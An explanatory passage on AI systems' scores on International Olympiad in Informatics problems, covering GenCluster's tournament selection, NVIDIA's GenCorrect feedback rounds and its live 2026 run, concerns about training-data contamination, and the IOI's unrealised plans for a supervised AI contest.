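An earlier version of the benchmark gave models a tool that graded their programs as they worked. Vals AI warns that results from that version are not comparable with the current ones, so the two sets of scores can't be used to measure how fast the models improved.

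Test conditions can matter as much as the model. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 on Migrations, a problem from the 2025 contest. The model was set to medium reasoning and had one attempt without feedback. It scored below the average contestant and less than half the gold medalists' average. Given those conditions, this result alone does not show that AI systems were still worse at IOI problems than most of the students.

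### Gold with open-weight models

In October 2025, Samadi and colleagues became the first to reach gold on the 2025 problems with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Their method, GenCluster, groups the model's programs for each subtask by their outputs, much as o1-ioi's scaffold did.

The new part is a tournament. The scaffold takes the program with the longest reasoning from each cluster and matches it against programs from ten other clusters, chosen at random. In each match, the model reads both programs and picks the better one. The scaffold varies which program comes first, because models can favour one position. It then ranks the clusters by their wins and submits programs from the top ones, starting with the hardest subtask.

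Samadi and colleagues tried several selection rules on the same pool of programs, with 50 submissions per problem:

| Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Random, no clusters | 300.10 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the whole pool | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, longest reasoning from each cluster | 446.75 |

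Clustering helped little without a good way to rank the clusters. Submitting programs from the largest clusters was no better than choosing at random, probably because most programs for a hard subtask are wrong and many share the same mistake. Most of the gain came from the tournament, which suggests that gpt-oss-120b could often identify a better program even when it rarely wrote one.

Selecting by longest reasoning did worse than random choice here, although OpenAI had used that rule alone to take o3 past the gold threshold on the 2024 problems. Within the tournament, the rule added 40 points. A selection rule that works for one model may not work for another, so it is hard to guess how much OpenAI's undisclosed 2025 rule contributed.

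GenCluster was weakest on Migrations, where it earned only 22.09 points, according to Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*, a table of published results. OpenAI's system earned 65 on that problem, and the difference accounts for about half of the 87-point gap between the two systems' total scores. GenCluster outscored OpenAI's system on Triple Peaks, 87.66 to 75.29.

Other open-weight models followed. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported gold for its DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale on both the IOI and ICPC problems of 2025. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 439.28 points on the IOI set, less than one point above the gold threshold. That margin means little, since another run could easily lose a subtask. It is more striking that the model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. When NVIDIA later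 tested it with a single attempt per problem, it averaged about 223 points, too few for a medal. So about half of its gold-level score came from making many attempts and choosing among them.

### Learning from the judge's replies

NVIDIA's next systems used the judge's replies to write better programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, from September 2026, follows two models through each stage. Nemotron-3-Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, while Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion.

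The team collected 22,000 programming problems and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions for the small model to imitate. It then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only programs that earned full marks. The team trained the large model on fewer worked solutions and without reinforcement learning at this stage, partly because of the cost.

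Training the small model to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its average score for a single attempt from 130 points to 280, and reinforcement learning added only 11 more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged about 332 points.

At the contest stage, NVIDIA used a method called GenCorrect, which splits the limit of 50 submissions per problem into five rounds of ten. In each round, the model writes 200 programs for a problem, and the scaffold submits ten whose code looks as different as possible, so that they are less likely to fail in the same way. In the next round, the model receives some of the earlier programs, their subtask scores and the best score so far on each subtask. It then picks a subtask that still has points to gain and writes a new program for it.

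| Average score on the 2025 problems | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before the extra training | 130 | 273 |
| One attempt, after it | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, 10 submissions | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, 50 submissions | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| 200 programs, all of them submitted | 461 | 505 |

The last row ignores the submission limit, so it shows roughly how many points selection can lose. The small model's first ten submissions scored about 100 points less than 200 programs would have earned if all of them had been submitted. Over the next four rounds, GenCorrect made up the whole difference within the limit, but it needed 1,000 programs per problem.

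It is less clear how much of this gain came from the feedback. Each round also added ten submissions and 200 programs, which would have raised the score somewhat even without feedback. NVIDIA did not publish a comparison with five rounds and no feedback.

The ICPC results offer some indirect evidence that the feedback helped. The ICPC judge only reports whether a program passes, and the large model improved from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 after two rounds, then stopped improving. NVIDIA suggests that a pass or fail gives the model less information than subtask scores do. That seems plausible, but the remaining problems may also have been too hard for the model.

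The large model benefited more from the rounds, starting 17 points behind the small one and finishing 34 ahead. The two were only 13 points apart on a single attempt, so that score would have been a poor guide to which model was better under contest rules.

### Why a live run is stronger evidence

All these tests used problems that had been public for months, so the problems may have been in the models' training data. NVIDIA removed the 2025 problems from its own training data, but this wouldn't erase anything the models it started from had already learned about them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the worked solutions, could also have been trained on the problems.

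Comparing scores across years can reveal contamination, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment with GPT-5.5, the model's scores fell from a 2022 problem to one from 2024 and then to Migrations, while the average student's score barely changed. This would be expected if the model had seen more discussion of the older problems, but three problems are too few to be sure. Vals AI reports that the 2026 set, released after the models it tested were trained, is the hardest for many of them. Students also found that set harder. According to the IOI, the gold cutoff in 2026 was 361.12 points, 77 points lower than in 2025.

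NVIDIA also tuned its system on the 2025 problems to prepare for the 2026 contest, trying different teacher models and settings and keeping the ones that scored best. Any system tuned this way will look somewhat better on those six problems than on new ones.

Old problems have the advantage of letting a team repeat the test. NVIDIA averaged its final GenCorrect scores over five runs, while a live entry gets only one. The best evidence would be a live run followed by repeated runs of the same system, and NVIDIA came close to providing that in 2026.

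### NVIDIA's run at IOI 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, in August. The top student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). NVIDIA ran a version of its large model during the contest, before the problems were public, and it scored 535.4 points.

To make this special version, NVIDIA first trained the large model on worked solutions from a stronger teacher model, GLM-5.2. This training raised the model's single-attempt average on the 2025 problems from 50.7% to 59.4%. NVIDIA then stored the model's parameters less precisely, which lowered the average to 52.8% but made the system 3.7 times as fast. NVIDIA judged that generating more programs would outweigh the lost accuracy.

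For the fifth round, the team also raised the number of programs per problem from 200 to 1,000. The scaffold ran these on 100 generated inputs and ranked them with a scoring script the model had written. Over the five rounds, the model wrote 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest. If they averaged about 84,000 tokens, as in NVIDIA's earlier tests, the total was roughly 0.9 billion tokens. That is far fewer than GenCluster used, although NVIDIA's model was much larger. To finish in time, the company used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once.

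| | OpenAI in 2025 | NVIDIA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 533.29 | 535.40 |
| Gold threshold | 438.30 | 361.12 |
| Best student | 591.23 | 498.27 |
| Lead over the best student | −57.94 | +37.13 |
| Programs per problem | Undisclosed | 1,800 |
| Hardware | Undisclosed | Up to 760 chips |
| IOI supervision | None | None |

The two scores are almost equal, but NVIDIA's is the better result because the 2026 problems were harder for the students. OpenAI's system finished 95 points above the gold threshold for its year, and NVIDIA's finished 174 above. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* says that, to its authors' knowledge, NVIDIA's system is the first AI system to outscore the best student on any IOI problem set.

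After the contest, the team ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score was within that range, so it was not a lucky outlier, and the extra preparation for the last round may have added very little. All five scores were high enough for gold, but the lowest was just below that of Xu, the best student, so beating Xu was likely but not guaranteed.

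As with OpenAI's entry, nobody from the IOI supervised the run, and the score is not in the official rankings. NVIDIA says its system used the same submission platform as the students, followed the same time and submission limits, and had no internet access. Again, only the company vouches that no humans helped. But NVIDIA has published its prompts and selection rules, and it plans to release the model and the code. Outsiders could then check whether the system reaches such scores without help, which they can't do for OpenAI's system.

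NVIDIA cautions that the models and the students did not have equal resources. The five-hour limit also affects them differently. Xu told Raxmatullayeva (2026), in *From code to reasoning*, that contestants spent more than two of the five hours turning their solutions into code. Coding time hardly limits a system that writes hundreds of programs in parallel.

OpenAI's system had already beaten every human team at another major contest, the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where it solved 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

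### Other results from 2026 and the plan for an AI contest

NVIDIA's score on the 2026 problems was soon beaten. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (October 2026) reports 600 out of 600 for an open-source system that splits the work into solving, reviewing and verifying. Codeforces graded the system's programs on hidden tests. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra also got full marks on the 2026 problems in Vals AI's test. None of these was a live entry, but the results make it more plausible that an AI system could beat the best student without human help.

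OpenAI does not seem to have published a result from the live 2026 contest, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* had named as the company's likely next target.

IOI 2026 probably had no supervised AI contest for either company to enter. In February 2026, the IOI set up a working group that included Tan and Niemelä, who wanted a clear plan by June. The scientific committee had asked for clear requirements, and the International Committee's interest was "cautious but open". But the published overview of the IOI 2026 contest week lists no AI contest, and no results from one appear to be public. The on-site format that delegates had favoured in 2025 therefore seems not to have been used in 2026.
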